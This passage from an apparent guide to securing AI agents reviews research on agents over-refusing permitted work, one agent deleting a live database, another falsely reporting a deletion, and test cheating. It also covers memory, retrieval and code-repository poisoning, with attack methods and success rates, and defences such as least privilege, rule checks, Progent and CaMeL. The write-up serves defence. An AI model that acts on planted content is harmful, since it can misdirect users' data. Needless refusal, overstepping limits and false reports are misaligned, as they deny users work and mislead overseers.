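An agent could avoid most forbidden actions by refusing anything that looks dangerous. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured how much permitted work agents refuse for this reason. They started with openly harmful tasks and wrote three variants of each, with similar tools and steps: a forbidden task that looks routine, a permitted task that looks risky, and an ordinary permitted task. This gave 1,000 groups of four tasks.

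In the shop, the agent would be allowed to delete a table of test data with the owner's approval, even though this looks risky. It would not be allowed to send customers' addresses to an employee's private mailbox "for the newsletter", which looks routine.

Yang and colleagues scored task completion and forbidden side effects separately, for 14 models and three harnesses. These are some of the results:

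| Model | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Stayed safe on forbidden tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

The uncensored Qwen model completed far more permitted work than the other Qwen model but also did far more harm, which suggests a trade-off between safety and completing work. But Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as much, so safety alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's low completion rate. As in the injection tests, a model can look safe because it is weak. SmolLM3-3B, for example, handled only 2.6% of all the tasks correctly. A builder should also compare an agent's results on the risky-looking tasks with its results on their ordinary versions, because an agent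 that fails both may lack the skill to do either.

Yang and colleagues then trained a second, smaller model to revise the agent's reasoning just before each action. Its training examples included unsafe plans and unnecessary refusals. Across ten configurations, it raised completion of the risky-looking tasks by 18.2 percentage points on average and safety on the routine-looking ones by 5.4.

For GPT-5.5, completion doubled to 57.8% and safety on the routine-looking tasks stayed at 99.5%. But its safety score across all four variants fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so it must have become less safe on at least one of the others. The training also mattered, because when an untrained model did the revising, GPT-5.5 completed 46.7% of the risky-looking tasks and stayed safe on only 87.6% of the routine-looking ones.

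Language models simulated the tools and scored the runs. Human scores were within one point of the automatic ones in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for safety, but on a four-point scale, a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail. The forbidden tasks began as harmful requests, so AgentBoundary tests whether an agent notices that it shouldn't do what someone asked, but doesn't test whether it would invent a harmful way to do something harmless.

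### What to put in the test

To find such inventions, the shop needs tasks whose easiest solution is forbidden. It could give the agent a copy of the database with many old orders, forbid it to delete any, and ask for a load time below 200 ms. The index tool should work in half of the runs and fail in the rest, where deletion is then the only way to reach the target. In those runs, the agent should report that 600 ms is the best it can do.

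Some tasks should test whether the agent knows when to stop. The shop might prepare three copies of the system and, in each, ask the agent to drop an old table if nothing uses it. In the first copy, the checkout reads the table, and in the second, nothing does. In the third, the usage records are missing, and the agent should look elsewhere or report that it can't tell. An agent that always drops the table fails in the first copy, and one that always refuses fails in the second. The log should also show that the agent checked for uses before it decided.

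After each run, a program should compare the final state with a snapshot from before the run and flag every change that the task didn't permit. Checking only for expected damage, such as missing orders, would miss a new background script or a changed password. The program should also check the tool calls, using a log that the agent can't edit, because the database won't show that the agent sent an email or that a correct result was a lucky guess.

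The shop should then compare the agent's report with what the program found. The gym agent told Andrew what it had done, whereas an agent in *Agents of Chaos* falsely reported that it had deleted a secret. An honest report gives the shop a chance to repair the damage, though it doesn't excuse the action. The shop should record the rate of false reports separately from the rates of completed tasks, forbidden effects and actions taken before checking.

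Detecting rare failures takes many runs. At the 5.1% rate in *Instrumental Choices*, the shop would need 58 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the forbidden shortcut at least once. The shop should remove all production credentials from the test copy before the first run. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the live database.

### Whether clearer instructions are enough

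TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes a plan, prompted by Andrew's story, to add one safeguard to every agent prompt. Some evidence supports this approach. In the coding experiment with contradictory tests, a single sentence about priorities stopped the cheating completely.

Engadget doubts that Andrew could have prevented the problem by wording his request differently, since few people would think to forbid removing strangers from a waiting list. A general rule against changing other people's bookings would have covered it, but the agent would still have had to apply the rule to something it regarded as a test.

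According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, the PocketOS agent had a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The agent quoted the rule afterwards and said it had violated its principles. However, it had deleted the volume through Railway's API, not through git, which tracks changes to code, so the rule didn't literally apply. The case is weaker evidence of disobedience than the agent's confession suggests, but it shows how easily a list of forbidden commands can leave something out.

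Broader wording may not help when the agent has misread the situation, because a warning can't supply a fact that the agent hasn't looked up. Lin and colleagues added a warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe, and it had no clear effect on any of the three agents. With only about 43 cases per agent, though, they could have missed a moderate effect.

*Instrumental Choices* showed that explicit prohibitions don't reliably prevent shortcuts either. There is less evidence about needless tool calls. Chen and colleagues found that prompting Qwen2.5-7B to use tools lowered its score on grade-school maths from 90.2% to 64.6%, but they didn't report testing prompts that ask for fewer calls.

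Clear instructions take little effort to write and are sometimes very effective, so the shop should write them, especially where two goals conflict. It should tell its agent never to delete orders. If the agent tries anyway, the harness should reject the deletion or hold it for a person to approve.

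## Keep false and hostile content out of documents and memory

A rule against deleting orders wouldn't stop the shop's agent from dropping a table that the runbook wrongly describes as unused, because doing so would seem consistent with its instructions. To prevent this, the shop has to control what gets into the runbook and the agent's notes, and how far the agent relies on them.

### The four stages of a poisoned item

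A poisoned note goes through four stages before it does harm: someone writes it where the agent will read it, the agent or its harness stores it, a later request retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. A planted runbook page goes through only three stages, because writing the page already stores it.

Suppose a customer's ticket mentions, among some ordinary complaints, that the shop retired its payment-tokens table last year. The agent reads the ticket while looking for complaints about speed and saves the remark as a fact about the database. Weeks later, an engineer asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent finds the saved note and drops the table, though nothing in that session looks like an attack.

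The storing stage is the least visible. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study from June, describe four ways in which text enters an agent's long-term memory:

- The text contains an explicit instruction to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The agent has a standing instruction to save anything relevant, and it judges that the text qualifies.
- The harness has the model summarise a long history when the input fills up or the session ends, and the text survives into the summary.
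- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, which includes whatever the text made it do.

Only the first needs a command. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, and usually no program checks the selection before the harness saves it.

### Why a few planted entries can win a search

Most agents search their documents and memory by meaning as well as by exact words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. When a request q arrives, the harness compares its vector E(q) with the vector E(d) of each stored entry d:

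cos(q, d) = E(q)·E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖).

It then adds the k entries with the highest scores to the model's input. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The score measures whether an entry is about the request, not whether it is true. A genuine runbook page on the checkout may mention the payment-tokens table once among twenty others, while an attacker can write a short page only about whether that table is still in use. Suppose five such pages score 0.85 each, the best genuine page scores 0.70, and the harness returns the five highest-scoring entries. The model then receives only planted text. Adding more genuine pages wouldn't help unless some scored above 0.85.

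*PoisonedRAG* (2024) demonstrated this on systems that answer questions from a document collection. Planting five texts per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The attacker had to choose the questions in advance and be able to add texts to the collection. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needs only one planted text per question.

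Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, extended the attack to agents that drive cars, answer questions and handle medical records. With less than 0.1% of the stored entries poisoned, the agents retrieved a poisoned entry in 82% of cases and carried out the attacker's action in 63%. Performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary quality test would probably have missed the poisoning. But the conditions were demanding, because the attacker had to be able to write directly to the agent's database and know which embedding model it used, and the user's request had to contain a special trigger phrase. Knowing the embedding model mattered less than the other conditions, because triggers made for one model often worked on another.

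An attacker can plant false content in an agent's memory through ordinary requests, without access to the database. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, called MINJA. The targeted agents saved past requests and their own reasoning as examples for later use. The attacker's requests led a medical agent to reason that one patient's data was now stored under another patient's number. When someone later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved that reasoning, copied it, and looked up the wrong patient.

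Across three kinds of agent running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agents followed the planted reasoning 76.8% of the time. The attack's main assumption is that all users share one memory. Many harnesses keep each user's memory separate, which blocks the attack unless the attacker takes over an account. Some of these systems ask the user for feedback before they save a record, but that offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

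### Poison that arrives during ordinary work

Two studies from 2026 assume a weaker attacker, who can't access the agent's memory or talk to it, and can only write something that the agent will read while working for someone else.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 such attacks, and tried it on OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes agent. Both agents ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each test had two sessions. After the first, a language model checked whether the planted instruction was in the agent's memory. In the second, a user made a related request, and the test recorded whether the answer reflected the instruction. The table's figures for later use count only cases where the agent had stored the instruction.

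| What the planted text looks like | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| One claim repeated in several places | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact written like a policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
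| A false record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task that puts a harmful step into a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives the chance that an attack gets all the way through, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The real rates could be higher or lower, partly because the harness labelled the planted text as untrusted in the email, Slack and web tests, which a harness in real use might not do.

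*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) tested poison that arrives by email or calendar invitation. In one scenario, the attacker sends an email giving a false new address for a colleague. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The study ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four models. The agents stored the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time when the user made the request the attacker had planned for. The storage rate was higher than in MPBench, probably because these agents put every incoming message through memory, whereas OpenClaw and Hermes choose what to keep.

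They also tested the same agents with a standard injection from AgentDojo. Three of the five memory systems almost never followed it but regularly acted on poisoned memories, so an agent can pass the injection test and still be vulnerable to memory poisoning.

Some memory systems extract the important facts from incoming text and rewrite them before saving, but attacks can still get through. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached success rates of up to 95% against such systems. They also point out that workplace assistants increasingly keep one memory for a whole team, so a message from any member, or from one stolen account, can affect everyone's results.

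### Whether eager agents are easier to poison

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to exploit. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, summarises its memory more often, and loads all its memory into the model's input at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in many ways, and comparing them can't separate the effect of writing memories from the effect of retrieving them.

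Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, offer a better test. They gave the same agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, five different memory systems. A tool result in the first session contained one poisoned instruction, such as a false preference to forward invoices, and the agent then carried on with ordinary tasks in new sessions. These are the results for 93 sequences of tasks in which the attacker hadn't tuned the text to the memory system:

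| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

The systems ranked in the same order by how often they retrieved the poison and by how often the agent obeyed it. Obedience did not consistently rise with the amount of poison stored. Graphiti stored almost every poisoned item but mostly returned short facts that left the instruction out, so it did about as well as Mem0, which stored far fewer.

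How an agent treats the text it retrieves seems to matter, as well as how often it retrieves it. When the attacker tuned the text to each system, the agent with Letta obeyed it in 46% of later tasks, compared with 30% for Memora, although Memora still retrieved it more often. In the July study, the agents were least likely to act on poison when they used ExpeL, which presents memories as examples of past work instead of established facts.

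So the claim holds for retrieval, at least across these five systems, but the evidence about writing is weaker. Retrieving less also makes memory less useful. In a further test, MemoryDojo filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations and then asked a question about them. A-MEM and Memora, which retrieved the most poison, answered 77% and 75% of the questions correctly, while the other three answered 64% to 70% correctly.

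### How the risk grows with each request

A poisoned note gets another chance to do harm at every matching request. Let s be the probability that the agent stores an item, and h the probability that a later matching request leads to harm. If the requests are independent, the probability of at least one harmful result after n of them is

s(1 − (1 − h)^n).

With s = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the risk is 10% after one request, 34% after five, and 50% after thirty. It can't go higher, because half of the attempts never reach memory. But an attacker who files four tickets instead of one would raise the chance of storage to 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%, and the risk after thirty requests would rise with it.

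The formula also suggests that a filter at retrieval has to be very good to make up for a poor one at storage. Halving s cuts the risk after thirty requests from 50% to 25%, while halving h only cuts it to 48%. Even with h = 0.01, the risk would still be 13%.

Real requests aren't independent. In MemoryDojo's tests with crowded memories, the agent with Memora obeyed the poison in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of sequences. The formula predicts 68% for a sequence of average length, so the harm was concentrated in fewer sequences than chance would produce. The table shows an even stronger concentration for Letta, which had trouble in about one sequence in six, but in nearly every task of those sequences. When a poisoned note causes one visible mistake, the shop should therefore assume that the next tasks are at risk and stop the agent from using its memory until someone has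 checked it.

A poisoned entry can also lose its effect over time. In four of the five systems, the agent followed it less often over sequences of up to 60 sessions, because newer entries competed with it. With Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the model's input, the agent continued to follow it around 15% of the time.

The shop can measure these rates for its own agent by extending its injection test over several sessions. It would plant a false statement in a ticket, let the agent read it, and then run twenty ordinary tasks in new sessions. A script would record whether the statement entered memory, which tasks retrieved it, and whether it changed a tool call. The test should start with a copy of the agent's real notes, because an agent with an empty memory would have little else to retrieve and the test would overstate the risk.

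### Poisoned code repositories

Coding agents open a software project's files, run its tests and build on what they find. The agent opens a planted file in the course of its task, so the file doesn't have to rank high in a similarity search.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, hid harmful code in real open-source projects and gave agents ordinary development tasks on them. The code sent data out, deleted files, changed security settings or left a back door. Their automated attacker could try repeatedly and learn from the agent's reactions, and it succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (72%). Back-door attacks succeeded 96% of the time, while attacks that stole data or deleted files succeeded a little over half the time.

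They then tried the 384 successful repositories on other combinations of four harnesses and twelve models. Changing the model within one harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, whereas changing the harness around one model moved it by at most 9. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 28% to 29% in every harness, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2 were never below 49%. The rate was sometimes much lower for newer versions. On matched cases, it fell from 56% for GLM-5.2 to 28% for GLM-5.3. These rates don't estimate how often an agent would meet or run harmful code in practice, because every repository in the set had already fooled at least one agent.

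Yang, Hou and colleagues advise developers to choose a safe model before choosing a harness. This advice is compatible with the MemoryDojo results, where changing only the memory system made a large difference, because a memory system decides which text reaches the model, while a coding harness mostly opens whatever file the model asks for. The four harnesses were also existing products with similar designs, so the small differences between them don't show how much a harness with stricter controls could help.

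### Mistakes the agent stores itself

An agent can also poison its memory without any attacker. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes an agent that played the original Pokémon game and became fixated on tea, an item that game doesn't have. In remakes of the game, the player must bring tea to a thirsty guard.

In the worst cases, which Google calls context poisoning, false statements about the game spread through the agent's goals and its summary of past events. These errors often took a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the agent pursued irrelevant or impossible goals. It also sometimes adopted odd strategies, such as letting all its Pokémon faint instead of trying to find its way out of a place. This took it to the nearest Pokémon Center but cost half its money.

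Errors like these are hard to remove because the agent keeps copying them. If it corrects its summary but not its list of goals, the error can return in the next summary. A false belief can also keep the agent from finding the evidence against it. For example, the note that indexes slow the shop down would keep the agent from finding out that they don't.

Saved procedures carry a similar risk. Dash and colleagues warn that when Hermes revises a procedure, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated. They were concerned about steps an attacker had planted, but a harmful step the agent added by mistake would survive in the same way.

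Checking who sent a message doesn't help here, because the agent wrote the note itself. Instead, the shop can have the agent store measurements with their times and conditions, as it would when restarting a stuck run. The agent can also mark any conclusion as untested until a second trial on a copy of the database confirms it.

### Injection detectors miss most polite poison

According to Shahriar and colleagues, most published defences for agents target injection attacks, and fewer address poisoning. Dash and colleagues tried four injection detectors on memory poisoning, and none worked well. The best was PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injected instructions. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. DataFilter flagged 53% of the harmless texts but only 23% of the attacks.

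PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks that contained commands or obvious repetition, but only 43% of those written as facts, past successes or ordinary procedures. Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning helped little. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they ran PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini. It detected 85% of poisoned messages that contained orders, but only 6% of those that contained polite requests or false statements. A message such as "Our colleague has a new email address" is hard to detect because it doesn't look like an injection and is often true.

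A low rate of false alarms can still mean a lot of work for a reviewer. If one text in a thousand were poisoned, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for each real attack it caught.

### Rules for what the agent may store

Torres and colleagues also built AM-Sentry, a defence specifically for memory. A language model scores each new item before the agent can store it, and a simple program uses the scores to decide whether to allow it. When the agent retrieves memories, a second check removes any that contain instructions, contradict trusted information, or contain claims from outside sources that the agent can't verify.

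The middle of its three storage policies shows how easily such scores can go wrong. The model rates an item from 0 to 1 for usefulness u, trustworthiness r, how well it can identify the origin o, and how much the item resembles an instruction t. The program admits the item if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6.

An instruction from an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so the second value is 0.8 and the program rejects it. Contact details have t = 0.1, which lowers the second value to 0.08. If the model rates the new address as essential (u = 1), the first value is at least 0.6 even if the model assigns zero trust to the message. With these values, the program would admit a false address from a stranger. In the experiments, this policy still let through at least 70% of the poisoned items.

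Under the strictest policy, one model directly assesses whether the item could change the agent's behaviour, for instance by redirecting messages, and rejects it if the risk is high. A second model then checks whether the item has manipulated the first. An average of 15% of the poisoned items got through with three of the four models as judges, but 77% did with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Adding the check at retrieval brought the rate of successful attacks below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

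On questions about a simulated working week, the defence slightly lowered most models' scores for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also needs up to two extra model calls for each new item and another at retrieval, which take time and money.

These are the best results against memory attacks among the defences described here, but the attackers didn't know about the defence or adapt to it. Injection defences looked just as strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively, so the shop shouldn't count on the 12%.

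### Sources, checks, expiry and rollback

The harness can add controls that don't depend on a model's judgement of the text. They are mostly ordinary record-keeping, and there is much less evidence about how well they work:

| Control | Main cost | Tested against memory attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Record where each entry came from | Many useful notes end up marked as untrusted | Partly, since AM-Sentry uses the source in its scores |
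| Limit who and what can write | The agent learns less from its work | Yes for AM-Sentry's storage rules, but not for fixed permissions |
| Check against an independent source | Extra calls, and some facts have no second source | No |
| Delete entries after a set time | True notes disappear too | No |
| Have a person review new entries | Staff time and delay | No |
| Restore an earlier version | Good notes made since then disappear | No |

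"No" means that none of the studies above tested the control, although Dash and colleagues recommend recording sources and setting narrower rules for writing.

The harness should record the source of each entry, because the model can't reliably tell where a statement in its input came from. The record would include the time, the session and the documents the agent had read. A summary should get the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, or a customer's claim could become trusted because the agent had summarised it. The drawback is that if the shop's agent reads one ticket early in a session, everything it notes afterwards counts as untrusted, including its own accurate measurements. Keeping tickets out of tuning sessions would avoid most of this problem.

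Limits on writing to documents and memory can be simple. The shop could allow only named employees to change the runbook. It could let its agent save numbers from the metrics tool automatically, in fixed fields, and hold any free text for review. An attacker can do little with a field that accepts only a load time. But the agent would need approval to save an unexpected lesson in its own words.

An independent check works only if the attacker can't write to both sources. Before the agent drops a table, it can check the database's own log for recent queries that used the table. A second runbook page is poor confirmation of the first, because the same person may have written both or copied one from the other. Counting how many entries agree can even help the attacker. In MPBench, repeating one claim in several places was the most reliable way to get it into Hermes's memory. *AgentPoison* (Chen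 et al.) similarly argues that defences that compare the retrieved entries with one another fail if the attacker has planted all of them.

Such checks are needed even when the agent has few tools. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, redesigned a medical report-writing system so that each agent could reach only the data and tools it needed. The success rate of attacks through poisoned reference records fell from 31% to 10%, and the reports became more accurate. But of the 35 attacks of all kinds that still worked, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. An agent can report a false diagnosis without using a forbidden tool, because writing a diagnosis is its job. Kearns recommends checking the diagnosis by some means other than the language model, but he didn't test this. His poisoned records also contained instructions, so he tested something closer to prompt injection than to false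 facts that persist in memory.

Expiry limits n in the formula above. If the shop deletes each note after five matching requests, the risk in the example falls from 50% to 34%, but this modest gain also means losing every true note. Expiry makes more sense for facts that go out of date anyway, such as which table is unused, because the agent can check them again when the notes expire. If a note were renewed just because the agent had used it, poison that works would never expire.

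A person who reviews every new entry would soon approve them without reading them, so the shop can reserve review for entries that could change a serious action, such as contact addresses, claims that something is unused, and saved procedures. The reviewer should see the original ticket beside the note, because a false address looks normal on its own.

Rollback is for attacks that the other controls miss. The harness keeps dated copies of the memory, and staff restore the last one from before the poison arrived. Deleting only the original entry often isn't enough, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may record what it did and so create a new poisoned entry. With tuned attacks in MemoryDojo, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later entries, depending on the memory system. If the harness has recorded which entries the agent had read when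 it wrote each note, staff can find the later poisoned entries and keep the good notes. Otherwise, they have to discard everything since the first poisoned entry.

Restoring the memory doesn't reverse what the agent did while it relied on the false note. The shop should use the harness's log to list every session that retrieved the note or one of its copies, and check each tool call that followed.

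## Restrict what each tool can do

If the shop takes away the agent's permission to drop tables, the agent can't drop one, whether because of a planted page, an injected ticket or its own mistake. Restoring the agent's memory can remove a false note, but it doesn't bring back a table that the agent dropped because of that note.

### Least privilege

A program should have only the permissions its task needs, which is called the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder published it in 1975 with several other principles of secure design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) applies these principles to agents. The harness checks every tool call (complete mediation) and refuses any call that no rule allows (fail-safe defaults).

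These checks have to run outside the model. A rule in the agent's instructions makes a forbidden call less likely, but the model can still break it. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, every deletion it attempts fails. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do by mistake or because of an injection. The shop should therefore judge each tool by the most harmful call it would accept.

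Limits outside the model are also easier to test. An engineer can log in to a test copy of the system with the agent's account and try to delete an order, whereas measuring how often a model deletes orders takes dozens of runs.

### Fewer tools, narrower credentials, tighter arguments

The simplest restriction is to remove tools that the task doesn't need. The next is to limit the credentials of the remaining tools, for instance by replacing the shop agent's administrator account with one that can't delete rows or drop tables. If a tool needs a powerful credential, the harness can hold it and make the call itself. Anthropic's reason for this, quoted in Willison (2026), is that nobody can steal a credential from an environment it never entered. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, found its token in a file unrelated to its task, according to the AI Incident Database.

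A tool that accepts any database command can do everything its database account can. The shop could replace it with several tools that each do one thing and accept only certain arguments. A cache tool might take a size between 64 and 1,024 megabytes, and an email tool might accept only addresses in the staff directory. Limits on arguments matter because the most effective attacks in *MCPTox* changed one argument of a call that the user had asked for, so removing unneeded tools wouldn't have stopped them.

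### Sandboxes and ways to undo an action

A coding agent needs to run commands, and nobody can list every safe command in advance. The builder can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that gives it access only to chosen files and network addresses. Anthropic uses sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers) and limits on outgoing traffic for its Claude products. It has put more engineering work into these than into supervising what the agent does.

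InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most surprising security failures occurred along network routes that the sandbox permitted. A list of allowed addresses can easily leave such a gap. If the list includes a file-sharing site, for example, an injected instruction could make the agent upload data to the attacker's account on that site.

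The builder can make mistakes inside the permitted area reversible. The shop could replace deletion with a tool that hides old orders, and let a separate program remove them a week later if nobody objects. The harness should save every setting before the agent changes it. Backups need a different credential and storage location from the live data, since PocketOS lost its live data and backups in one call. Even then, restoring a nightly backup could lose up to a day of orders.

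### Rule checks

Some permissions depend on the situation. An airline's agent has to be able to cancel bookings, but only those that the fare rules allow it to cancel. A rule check tests each proposed call against the current data before the tool runs:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests such checks on τ²-bench, a simulated airline help desk. The agent gets the airline's policy in writing, but the tools carry out any correctly formatted call, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong and no tool returned an error. The agent might then report success, and neither it nor its operator would have a reason to look again.

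The four rules in the main test covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hadn't read. They raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five runs each. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a rule blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The smaller rise on the other 24 tasks could be chance. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the rules and in at most one of 16 without them, because the rule checked the booking record rather than relying on what the customer said.

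The rules varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with a correct solution to the task, and also removed each rule in turn from a set of five:

| Rule | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
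| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

They attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation rule. The rule was certainly accurate, but if it accounted for most of the 12-point gain, removing it should have reduced the gain by more than 2 points. Differences this small may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the main gain ran from 4 to 21 points. A more practical problem is that 40 of the baggage rule's 42 blocks stopped a call that the task required.

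Rule checks added little in two further tests. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden calls, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks, largely because of a faulty rule, though the drop could be chance. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, the rule blocked nothing in 200 cases. A builder who can change the tool itself should therefore put the check there, and use a separate rule check for tools that accept forbidden calls.

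The study has one positive result in one domain, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules for the same tasks they tested them on. They didn't test whether firmer instructions would have helped as much. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran this comparison only once, and the uncertainty interval for the gain nearly reaches zero. A blocked agent may also still not know how to finish the task. In one task, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed all five runs.

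Their harness let a call through if the rule check itself crashed, which keeps a software bug from blocking work. For a deletion or a payment, though, the shop should block the call if the check crashes.

### Progent's rules for each task

Fixed rules are too coarse when the same call is right for one task and wrong for another. An agent asked to email Alice needs the tool that sends email, while an agent asked to summarise the inbox doesn't. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each request. An ordinary program then checks every tool call and its arguments against the policy, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

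In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so the program blocks the call.

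The injection could also fool the model into proposing such a rule. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with each proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any update that allows something new needs approval. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares each update with what was already allowed, so the model can't add a new permission unnoticed. Only 6% of updates in the experiments needed approval.

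On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness. But the approver in that experiment accepted every new permission, so Progent's guarantee did not apply. The 1.0% rate therefore shows that the model usually wrote sensible rules under attack. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to make the malicious call look pre-authorised succeeded no more often, at 2.6%, but it may have been a weak attack because its polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Usefulness under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used handwritten policies and found no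 successful attacks in its comparison, while the agent still completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks under attack.

### CaMeL's fixed plan and tracked data

Progent checks the arguments of a call but doesn't track where they came from. If the policy lets the agent email any customer, it will accept an address that an attacker planted in a ticket. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, records the origin of every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate this kind of plan with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at three:

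1. A planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address, and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the chat messages in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
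4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value, recording its sources and who may read it. A value computed from others keeps their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the chat. It can only influence which of the planned branches runs, or make the second model return a false value, such as the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The fifth step is meant to catch this. For example, a policy that requires the recipient's address to come from the staff directory would reject an address from a chat message.

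According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of its published results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL's designers showed that it can leak private information indirectly, for example when an attacker makes the program raise an error that depends on a secret value.

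CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software searches the program's possible paths for one that breaks a rule, such as isolating a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it returns it to the planning model, which can revise the program. In the shop, a rule could require every plan that changes the database to save a copy of it first.

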